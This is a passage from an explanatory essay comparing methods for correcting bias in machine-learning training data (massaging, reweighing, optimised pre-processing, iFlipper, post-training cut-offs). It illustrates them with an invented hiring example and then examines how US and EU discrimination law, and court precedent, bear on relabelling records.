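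The employer filled six jobs from five male and five female applicants, so parity gives three jobs to men. Any method that reaches parity, fills exactly six jobs and keeps the men in order must refuse him, because he ranks fourth among the men. He can keep his place only if the employer adds jobs, accepts some remaining gap between men's and women's hiring rates, or corrects a ranking that marked him down for his ethnicity.

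### Promoting without demoting, and the reverse

An employer can close the gap by relabelling some rejected women as hired and leaving the men's labels alone. The number of women to relabel is the parity gap times the size of the protected group, here 0.4 × 5 = 2. Four of the five men and four of the five women then count as hired, which makes eight hires instead of six. The man the new applicant resembles still counts as hired.

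After the woman with a score of 40%, the next two on the list are non-native women with identical features and scores of 2%. The employer has to give the second promotion to only one of them, and a model can't reproduce that distinction. A retrained naive Bayes model scores both at 27% and rejects them, so it accepts four men and three women, a gap of 20 points. It still scores the new man at 69%.

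He is safe only if there is a job for everyone the model accepts. Suppose ten new people with the same features as the original ten apply for six jobs, and the employer takes the highest scores. He ranked sixth under the original model but now ranks seventh, because the woman who resembles the promoted one has risen to 94%.

Promotion alone is the right correction if the employer's only mistake was to refuse qualified women and there are enough jobs. In the earlier example with 40 such women, promotion changes exactly 40 labels. With a perfect ranker, all of those changes would be correct, whereas only half of massaging's changes were.

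Demotion alone changes the labels of two hired men, those with scores of 69% and 89%. Two people from each group then count as hired, and the new man's score falls to 22%. In the census data, this method would relabel about 6,350 of the roughly 9,900 high-earning men.

The objection to closing the gap this way, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection, is that it makes some people worse off and no woman better off. One reply is that some of the men had no claim to what they got. If an authority gave driving licences to men who had failed the test, it should stop doing so even if no woman gets a licence as a result. This reply requires evidence that the particular men had no such claim. Where the employer had wrongly accepted 40 men, demotion alone could correct all 40 labels.

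Another reply is that employers seldom leave jobs empty. If this one fills its six jobs in order of the new scores, it hires three men and three women, the same six people it would hire after promotion alone or after massaging. In this example, when the number of jobs is fixed, the employer's choice of which labels to change doesn't affect who gets hired.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the choice between promotion and demotion. Kamiran and Calders proved that if the total number of acceptances may vary, narrowing a perfect model's gap loses the least accuracy when outcomes change only in the smaller group. In the census data that group is women, and removing each point of gap lowers accuracy by about 0.33 points, compared with 0.44 when promotions and demotions must be equal in number. But if the advantaged group is smaller, demotion alone loses the least accuracy. An engineer who only minimizes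 accuracy loss could therefore level down unintentionally.

### Comparing men and women within the same category

Sometimes part of a gap has an acceptable explanation. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proposes a version of massaging that leaves that part unchanged. In its example, a university has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex. But most of the women apply for medicine and most of the men for computer science, so the university accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women.

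Ordinary massaging would change 60 pairs of labels to remove this 12-point gap. Suppose the ranker uses only each person's sex and programme. Massaging then promotes women in computer science first, because they have the highest scores among the refused women, and demotes men in medicine first. The table shows the result.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted before | Accepted after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|
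| Women, medicine | 800 | 160 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Men, medicine | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0 |
| Women, computer science | 200 | 80 (40%) | 140 (70%) |
| Men, computer science | 800 | 320 (40%) | 300 (38%) |

The university had treated men and women equally within each programme, but massaging has introduced a difference in both programmes, so a man who applies for medicine now has a strong complaint.

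Žliobaitė and colleagues call their alternative local massaging. It has four steps:

1. Divide the records by the feature that explains part of the gap, such as the programme.
2. In each part, set a target halfway between the men's and the women's acceptance rates.
3. Train a ranker on that part alone.
4. Demote the lowest-scoring accepted men and promote the highest-scoring refused women until both groups reach the target. (If men have the lower rate in some part, the changes have to go the other way.)

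In the first example, both sexes are already accepted at the target rate in each programme, so nothing changes. In a second example, medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 points. The target rates are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, which would produce overall rates of 24% for women and 36% for men. So 12 points of the gap come from the choice of programme, and the researchers call the other 10 "bad discrimination". Local massaging removes those 10 points with 50 promotions and 50 demotions, whereas full parity would take 110 of each.

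The halfway target assumes that the people who made the old decisions judged merit correctly, then added a fixed bonus for men and subtracted the same amount for women, so about as many men gained as women lost. An employer with evidence only of wrongly refused women should use the men's rate as the target, so that no man loses. A target equal to each programme's overall acceptance rate would be worse. In the second example, it would be 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Medicine would look more selective than it is because so many of its applicants are women, so this target would replace bias by sex with bias by programme.

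Žliobaitė and colleagues tested local massaging with decision trees on census data from the United States and the Netherlands. In the American data, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so full parity in income would favour women over men who worked the same hours. When hours, age or marital status was used to explain the income gap, ordinary massaging overcorrected and left men worse off than comparable women. Local massaging brought the unexplained gap in the American data close to zero for every explanatory feature except the person's place in the household. It worked less well on the Dutch data. Accuracy fell by 5% at most.

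Someone has to decide which explanations are acceptable, and the researchers leave this to the law or to experts in the field. For example, a person's place in the household explains much of the American gap between men and women, but it is little more than a proxy for sex. The method also assumes that the explanatory feature hides no bias in the old decisions.

That assumption matters in the ten invented records. If job type is an acceptable explanation, almost nothing needs correcting, because everyone who applied for a board job succeeded, only women applied for education jobs, and the one woman in healthcare did better than the men. The new man then keeps his job, but the three refused women gain nothing, even if the employer set a higher bar for education jobs because women wanted them.

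Using several explanatory features at once creates a different problem, because smaller categories leave fewer people with anyone to be compared with, until everyone is unique and no discrimination is visible. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore grouped similar people with a clustering program, leaving out the features most closely tied to sex. Local massaging again removed the unexplained gap without overcorrecting. Local massaging also makes refusals easier to explain, because the employer can show a refused man how men and women fared in his own category, although he may still have been one of the men at the bottom of the list.

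### Changing weights instead of labels

Reweighing leaves every label as it was and makes some past cases count for more than others. Kamiran and Calders give each case the weight

weight = (share of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated) / (share observed)

Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so hired women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up only 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A refused woman gets 0.67, a hired man 0.75 and a refused man 2.

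This method needs no ranker, so it doesn't single out the non-native man for demotion. An employer could also publish the four weights, which is easier than explaining a list of altered records. But the new applicant can still be refused. The past applicants most like him are the two non-native men who applied for healthcare jobs, one hired and one refused. The hired man's record now has a weight of 0.75 and the refused man's has a weight of 2, so a model that decides by a weighted vote of these two records will refuse the new applicant.

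The naive Bayes calculation gives the same answer with weighted counts. The new man's score falls from 69% to 44%, while the score of a new applicant like the promoted woman rises from 40% to 69%. The reweighed model makes the same decisions as the massaged one for all ten applicants. The only difference for the new man is that he now loses narrowly.

Some learning programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe sampling methods, which duplicate some cases and delete others. Uniform sampling picks them at random within each combination of group and outcome, so an applicant's result may depend on chance. Preferential sampling picks borderline cases. In the ten records, it would delete the hired man whom the new applicant matches and duplicate the refused man who is next closest. That seems no better for the applicant than a changed label, and it is harder to notice because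 the training data no longer contains the evidence for his complaint.

In the census experiment, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a model that used seven neighbours. Reweighing kept accuracy high but gave a worse combination of accuracy and parity than massaging or preferential sampling.

### Limiting how far a record may change

Massaging limits the number of changed labels but not what happens to any one person. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, add a limit for each record. Their program looks for a random way of altering both features and labels. It keeps the altered data as close as possible to the original data overall, subject to two conditions:

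|(group's rate of an outcome) / (target rate) − 1| ≤ ε, for every group and outcome

expected distortion of a record ≤ c, for every possible record

The first condition controls group fairness, with a smaller ε meaning a smaller gap. For the second, the user assigns a penalty to each kind of change, and c limits the average penalty for people with a given record. Without the second condition, the program could satisfy everything else by replacing each person's record with that of a random member of the population.

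The two conditions can conflict. When Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 American records on reoffending, with c at 0.25, they found no solution once ε fell to around 0.2. They then relaxed c to 0.5, set ε at 0.1, and put a prohibitive penalty on changing anyone's label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". This penalty made the method a kind of promotion without demotion. The table shows the share of each group labelled "reoffended".

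| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Some people could still be worse off. The recorded rate of reoffending rose among middle-aged Caucasian men with one to three earlier offences, even though nobody's label had changed for the worse. The program had altered other people's features, which moved some reoffenders into that group.

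In a second experiment, on census income, Calmon and colleagues allowed at most a 10% chance of changing a high earner's label to "low". Such a limit suits the earlier case where 120 qualified men and 120 qualified women compete for 200 jobs. Each man's fair chance of a job was five in six, so the employer could allow at most a one in six chance of lowering his label. A model that predicts the majority label would then still accept new men like them, though the employer would need another way to share out the jobs.

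Unusually, the method also alters new applicants' features before the model evaluates them. In the reoffending data, one of the most common changes moved young men into the next age category. Two identical applicants from the same group have the same chance of being altered, but the program may change one file and not the other. An applicant refused on the basis of an altered file would find it hard to learn why.

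Boswell and Prakash raise a similar objection. If a case depends on the number of previous convictions, they argue, the system may compare it with cases whose numbers exist only in the algorithm. They also complain that nobody explains how to set the distortion limit, so whoever runs the program could choose any value without legal oversight. Calmon and colleagues do say they chose their penalties for demonstration and that practitioners can adjust them.

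The complaint about the limit is fair, but it applies more strongly to massaging, which has no limit for any one person. A written value for c at least gives a court or regulator something to dispute. An employer could defend its penalties as it would a similarity metric, by publishing them before it sees whose records change.

### Changing labels so that similar people match

The kind of relabelling in *iFlipper*, which aims at individual fairness, solves the problem

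minimise the number of changed labels, subject to Σ W × (difference between the two labels) ≤ m

The sum covers pairs of similar people, W measures how similar they are, and m is the most disagreement the user will tolerate. An exact solution would take too long on large data sets, so the program solves an easier version in which labels can take values between 0 and 1, then rounds them so that disagreement stays within m.

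On census income data, the changes raised a model's consistency score from 0.917 to 0.955, while accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.3%. *iFlipper* also compares the program with three earlier methods that alter features. With logistic regression and a consistency score of about 0.94, the program's accuracy was 84.4%, and the best of the earlier methods reached 82.6%.

These results don't include the gap between groups, and the researchers doubt that the program in its current form can directly support group fairness. Its effect on the gap depends on how the groups differ. In the earlier exam-grade example, men and women had the same grades, but the employer hired 90% of men with high grades and 60% of women with high grades. If people with the same grade count as similar and m is zero, everyone with a high grade becomes "hired" and everyone with a low grade becomes "refused", so the gap falls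 from 20 points to zero.

The gap can instead widen if one group has stronger records. Suppose 80 of 100 people in the advantaged group and 40 of 100 in the protected group have a strong record, and the employer hired 75% of strong candidates and 25% of weak ones from both groups, so the hiring rates are 65% and 45%. Setting m to zero labels all the strong candidates "hired" and all the weak ones "refused", which changes the rates to 80% and 40%. This makes the labels perfectly consistent but doubles the gap from 20 to 40 points.

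An applicant who loses under this method gets a reason he can understand, which is that the employer refused most people with his qualifications. But those refusals may reflect prejudice. If most of those people were women, and the employer usually refused women, he will be refused too.

### Correcting decisions after training

An employer can also train a model on the original records and then set a separate pass mark for each group. With pass marks of 70% for men and 30% for women, the employer accepts three men and three women from the ten records. The new man scores 69% and is refused. He can see that he missed the men's pass mark by one point and that a woman with his score would have passed. He can also check that no man with a lower score got a job.

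Kamiran and Calders considered separate cut-offs for men and women the best way, in theory, to combine accuracy with parity, but rejected them because the decision would depend openly on sex. Even where the law permits this, the new man faces comparison (b) in its clearest form.

Boswell and Prakash prefer corrections made during or after training. One they recommend, by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, changes only decisions near the border between acceptance and refusal. Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) give the rule in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*: if a score is within θ of 50%, the system accepts members of the protected group and refuses members of the advantaged group.

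This is the same as using two cut-offs, 50% + θ for the advantaged group and 50% − θ for the protected group. If θ is 20 points, the pass marks are 70% and 30%, so the rule changes the results for exactly the two people whose labels massaging changed. The new applicant is refused again, so if he is Plato, he loses under both the method that Boswell and Prakash recommend and the one they reject.

They are right about two other advantages. The past cases stay intact, so the correction doesn't contribute to what they call "incremental, perhaps imperceptible changes to precedent". The correction is also visible and easy to adjust. If the employer reduces θ to 15 points, it still accepts the woman with 40% but no longer refuses the man with 69%. It then hires four men and three women, and can see before deciding that closing the remaining 20-point gap would mean refusing him.

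Their case for corrections during training is weaker. They favour methods such as an explicit penalty for relying on group membership, which again leaves the records intact. But as with massaging, the penalty's effect on any one applicant is spread through the whole model. The short-haired women in Lipton and colleagues' simulation lost jobs because of a correction during training.

Boswell and Prakash also propose a safeguard that could be combined with any of these methods. People would have to consent to a decision by AI. A favourable decision would stand, but a human would reconsider each unfavourable one, including Plato's, without knowing that the AI had made it. But if the reviewers shared the old preference for men, they might accept the men whom the correction had refused and reopen the gap. The employer would also need a place for everyone the reviewers accepted.

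Some corrections made after training are hard to explain. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines a method that equalises error rates between groups by holding a lottery for people with middling scores. In the paper's loan example, a white applicant with a credit score of 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can get. Small and colleagues propose probabilities that change gradually with the score, as described earlier, which avoids such jumps between similar scores.

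Lohia and colleagues offer a correction that takes no favourable decisions away from the advantaged group. It finds members of the protected group whom the model would have scored much higher in the other group, and gives them the decision they would have received there. In the ten records, the woman with 40% would have scored 69% as a man, so she gets a job for that reason and not to meet a target. The two women with 2% would still have failed as men. The employer hires four men and three women, and the new man keeps his place.

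Lohia and colleagues compared their method with the border rule and the lottery on six problems from three data sets. Their method stayed closest to the original model's accuracy, and it never increased the number of people whose result depended on their group, which the other two sometimes did. The border rule came closer to equal acceptance rates in five of the six problems. Lohia and colleagues' method works only if more people can be accepted and the model uses group membership. If the model doesn't use it, changing a woman's recorded sex doesn't alter her score, so the method identifies nobody to help.

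### The methods compared

The second column gives the result for the new non-native man in the ten records, assuming the employer can hire everyone the method accepts.

| Method | New man's result | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Refused | A ranker free of other biases | Changed records; harm is hard to trace |
| Promotion only | Accepted | Spare places | More acceptances |
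| Demotion only | Refused | Evidence of wrongful acceptances | May help nobody |
| Local massaging, by job type | Accepted | An agreed, unbiased explanation for part of the gap | Leaves that part of the gap |
| Reweighing | Refused | A learner that can use weights | Similar harm without changed labels |
| Optimised pre-processing | Depends on the limits | Agreed penalties and limits | Alters new applicants' features |
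| *iFlipper* | Depends on the metric | A similarity metric | Can widen the gap |
| Separate cut-offs or border rule, at parity | Refused | Use of group membership in decisions | Equal scores, different results |
| Lohia and colleagues' correction | Accepted | A model that sees group membership; spare places | May leave a gap |

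## What discrimination law and precedent allow

An employer cannot choose among these methods on fairness and accuracy alone, because discrimination law limits when employers may use a person's sex or ethnicity. American and European law each forbid two kinds of discrimination, and an employer that relabels data to correct one kind risks committing the other.

### Two kinds of discrimination

In American law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because they belong to a protected group, and disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group without enough justification. European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination.

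The leading American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded black applicants more often than white ones. Neither requirement had much to do with performance in the jobs. The Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to such claims, sets out their three steps:

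1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A model trained on biased hiring records could easily fail the disparate impact test. Relabelling would reduce the impact, but the employer has to look up each past applicant's sex to decide whose label to change, and the rule against disparate treatment restricts the use of that information.

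*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) equates disparate treatment with individual unfairness. The two overlap only partly, because disparate treatment requires a protected characteristic to be the reason for the difference in treatment. If Plato compares himself with a similar man who succeeded earlier, that alone gives him no claim of sex discrimination. A private American employer can usually become stricter without having to give anyone a legal explanation. Plato has a better claim if he compares himself with a woman who succeeded.

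The new non-native man in the ten invented records might have a different claim. Massaging left no non-native labelled as hired, so he could argue that the relabelled system has a disparate impact by national origin. Equal hiring rates for men and women would not defeat that claim, and even a good overall result for non-natives might not. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that black candidates failed more often than white ones, but it ultimately promoted a larger share of the black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the favourable overall result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals.

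American law has also never required a parity gap of zero. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate usually counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the earlier records, where 120 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women were hired, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Massaging changes 20 pairs of labels to close the gap, but changing nine pairs would bring the rates to 55.5% for men and 44.5% for women, which puts the women's rate just above four-fifths of the men's. If the trained model reproduced those rates, eleven of the twenty demotions would be unnecessary under this test. However, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and meeting it does not guarantee that an employer will avoid liability.

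### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of their own racial group. Employers received the resulting percentiles, so two applicants with different raw scores could have the same reported score. Xu and Strohmer call this ranking within groups relative similarity. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

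If a hiring model's score counts as the result of such a test, as it probably does, the ban rules out separate pass marks for men and women. The border rule that Boswell and Prakash recommend amounts to two pass marks, so it may be illegal in American hiring. Massaging, which they reject, can at least be defended, because it alters the records of people whose applications ended long ago, and a group-blind model then scores every new applicant by the same rule. A model that receives sex as an input is much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

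The ban covers only employment, so it does not apply to the college in Binns's example that adds points to SAT scores, although the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions may.

### *Ricci* and the admissions ruling

In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. White candidates did better than the others, and no black candidate scored high enough to fill any of the posts then vacant. The city feared that black candidates would sue for disparate impact, so it threw the results out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city.

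In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that New Haven had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of firefighters' promotion exams because of the candidates' race. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The racial gap in results was not enough, since the exams were job-related and the city could not show that it had refused an equally good alternative.

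Before giving a test, the Court said, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution allows unequal treatment even where the evidence is strong.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found the universities' aims too vague for a court to measure and their racial categories too crude, and it objected that the programmes had no end point. It accepted that the government may sometimes use race to remedy specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. If the same standard applied to an employer that massages its records, the employer would struggle to meet it, because massaging does not identify any unlawful decision.

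The ruling concerned universities, however, and an older employment case is more permissive. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a Californian county promoted a woman who scored 73 in her interview to road dispatcher over a man who scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Court upheld the decision because the county was addressing an obvious imbalance and treated sex as one factor among several, without reserving any posts for women. The Court has not overruled *Johnson*, but the Office of Legal Counsel notes an argument that the Court's recent decisions have undercut the earlier cases on voluntary affirmative action.

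### Is changing training data unequal treatment?

No American court seems to have answered this for relabelled data, so the arguments come mainly from scholars.

Those who would allow relabelling point first to timing. New Haven acted after particular people had studied for an exam and passed it, whereas an employer relabels its records before anyone new applies. Lipton and colleagues observe that methods which use group membership only in training fit well with the kind of advance test design that *Ricci* permits. They cite the American law professor Pauline Kim, who argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that an employer may check an algorithm for bias and revise it for future use. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argued that the law does not treat every use of group membership as disparate treatment, and that using it to make an algorithm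 more accurate can be lawful.

The wording of Title VII also helps, because it forbids discrimination against an individual because of "such individual's" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied these words by asking whether changing the person's sex would have changed the result. With a group-blind model it would not, because the model also refuses a woman who differs from Plato only in sex.

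The opposing argument is that massaging is intentional discrimination because of its purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a neutral law is intentional discrimination if a legislature adopts it because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. An employer massages its records because this will raise women's hiring rate and lower men's. Leaving out the column for sex does not change that purpose, just as a literacy test for voters could be racial discrimination without mentioning race. Lipton and colleagues think that where the other features reveal sex completely, a group-blind model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly. They add that if the legal test were only whether the model uses the sex column, it would reward an employer for collecting features that predict sex and have nothing to do with the job.

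Jason Bent took a middle position in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). He argued that the law allowed some consideration of race in designing a fair algorithm, as affirmative action of the kind the Supreme Court had upheld in cases such as *Johnson*. The Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* weakened that defence.

The two sides disagree about whether legality depends on Plato's own sex or on the employer's reason for preparing the data as it did. On either view, the employer is safest if it changes labels it can show are wrong. A man has no legal claim to keep a test that undervalues women, just as New Haven's firefighters could not have insisted on an exam whose marking key had wrong answers. The employer is in a much worse position if it demotes qualified men to reach a target, because those label changes depend on sex and do not correct any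 errors.

### American federal policy in late 2026

According to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025), a US executive order of April 2025 aimed to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds, and other departments followed.

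In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. Under the Office's opinion, unequal results matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. The Justice Department announced that employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

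According to the opinion, even neutral steps taken to alter racial balance are intentional discrimination against the members of the group "who are balanced down". That would cover an employer who relabels training records by race and then trains a group-blind model. But the supporting authority is not conclusive. The opinion relies on a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts and on Justice Alito's dissent when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. The policy did not use applicants' race, and an appeals court had upheld it. The opinion also cites an appeals court decision that applied *Ricci* to sex.

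Several agencies have acted on the opinion or in the same direction:

- The EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports.
- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. OPM kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.
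- In October 2026 the EEOC announced that it had rescinded its 2012 guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination with effect from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines themselves, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

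The National Law Review notes that the June opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision and does not change Title VII, so rejected job applicants can still sue for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that many mortgage lenders remain exposed to liability under the Fair Housing Act and that some states have their own rules.

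An American employer whose records are biased against women may therefore be sued whether or not it relabels them. Women it refuses may sue for disparate impact if it trains the model on the original labels, and men it refuses may sue for disparate treatment if it relabels. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), courts cannot hold majority-group claimants to a higher standard of evidence. Federal agencies are also now more likely to support the men.

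### European Union law

Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably, on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. Because the definition includes "has been", a refused applicant can cite someone from the past, a comparison the Lipschitz condition does not allow. The applicant must still show that the protected characteristic was the reason, so a man claiming sex discrimination cannot rely only on the example of an earlier man who succeeded.

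An organisation can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. This test is stricter than the one the American government now favours.

EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has set limits in cases about public employment:

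- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to assess each candidate individually, and a man could still win on the strength of his own circumstances.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

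In the ten invented records, the demoted man outscored the promoted woman only because of the column for sex. If the original scores measure qualifications, replacing him with her resembles *Abrahamsson*. If the scores without that column measure qualifications, the two are equally qualified, and the employer may prefer her only after considering him individually, a step that massaging does not include. The Court has not ruled on relabelled data, and an employer might argue that a group-blind model gives no preference to anyone. A careful employer could have a person review each man whose result changed because of the relabelling.

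The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates training data as well as decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and the courts. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors.

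Relabelling could help with the first duty but breach the second. If an employer wrongly refused a qualified woman, changing her label corrects an error. In the earlier mortgage example, where every label was accurate, massaging adds ten errors. The Act sets no parity target and creates no new exception to the rules on positive action. It does require technical documentation that covers labelling procedures, so a developer would have to document the changes for regulators.

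Massaging also requires knowing each past applicant's group. Data protection law treats ethnicity, though not sex, as a special category of data that organisations may not normally process. The AI Act lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed widening the exception for sensitive data. Organisations can find the dates that apply to them in the consolidated text.

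### When the records are court cases

Boswell and Prakash are concerned mainly with courts, where a past case is more than evidence of how people once decided. In common law countries it can bind later judges. They make three objections that would not apply to an employer's files:

- Once a court has decided a case, only an appeal can change the outcome. An engineer who changes it in a data set bypasses that process.
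- People need to know the case they have to meet. A litigant who prepares by reading past judgments cannot prepare for outcomes that exist only in the training data.
- Altered records could shift precedent without anyone noticing, because nobody could tell whether a decision depended on an original outcome or a changed one.

They add that the engineers would in effect be making rules, in a technical language that the public cannot scrutinise. They want public consultation and then legislation before any court uses such a system, and they would limit AI to matters such as licences, visas and small civil claims.

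Their real examples are American risk scores for bail and sentencing and Australian plans to automate low-risk visa decisions. They do not suggest that anyone had changed the labels in either, and they do not name a court or agency that has used relabelled data. No public case of a court or agency using such data is widely known, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a changed label is hard to detect from outside.

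One reply to the first objection is that relabelling training data leaves the law reports unchanged, so lawyers can still cite the original judgment. This reply works well if a judge merely consults the model and then reads the cases, but not if the model decides, because its training data then take the place of precedents and the unchanged law report doesn't help Plato.

Another reply is that courts change the law themselves. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine that had allowed racially segregated schools, and few people now think it should have stood by the earlier cases. So departing from unjust precedents cannot be wrong in itself. But the judges in *Brown* heard argument from both sides and published their reasons, and the old decisions remained on record for anyone to read. Massaging changes the outcome of a case without any stated reason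 that a lawyer could dispute. The comparison supports correcting biased precedents, but it also supports Boswell and Prakash's objection to doing so out of sight.

The weakness in their third objection is that a model trained on unaltered judgments also shifts the law. Suppose judges granted six in ten applications of a certain kind. A model that follows the majority will grant all of them, and if the judges had granted four in ten, it would grant none. If the judges had been prejudiced against one group, the model could turn that prejudice from a tendency into a fixed rule. Boswell and Prakash themselves describe a related problem, in which police who patrol an area more heavily record more crime there, which then appears to justify the patrols.

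Relabelling carries an extra danger if the system's decisions become training data for its successor. That data would then include Plato's refusal as a genuine decision, with nothing to show that it came from a changed label. The refusal could be cited against later litigants even after the original records were restored. A court could guard against this by keeping both versions of the data and marking each decision that would have been different under the original labels.

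That record would also help with the second objection. The court could tell Plato that he would have won under the original records, and explain which cases it had relabelled and why. He could then argue that the original decisions in those cases were right. Without this information, he would be arguing from precedents that the system no longer follows.

American administrative law already imposes a similar requirement on public agencies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. This is close to treating fairness-in-hindsight as a presumption. An agency could meet the requirement by publishing its reasons for relabelling, but would fail it by relabelling without acknowledging the change. If it used race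 or sex to choose the labels, it would also have to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
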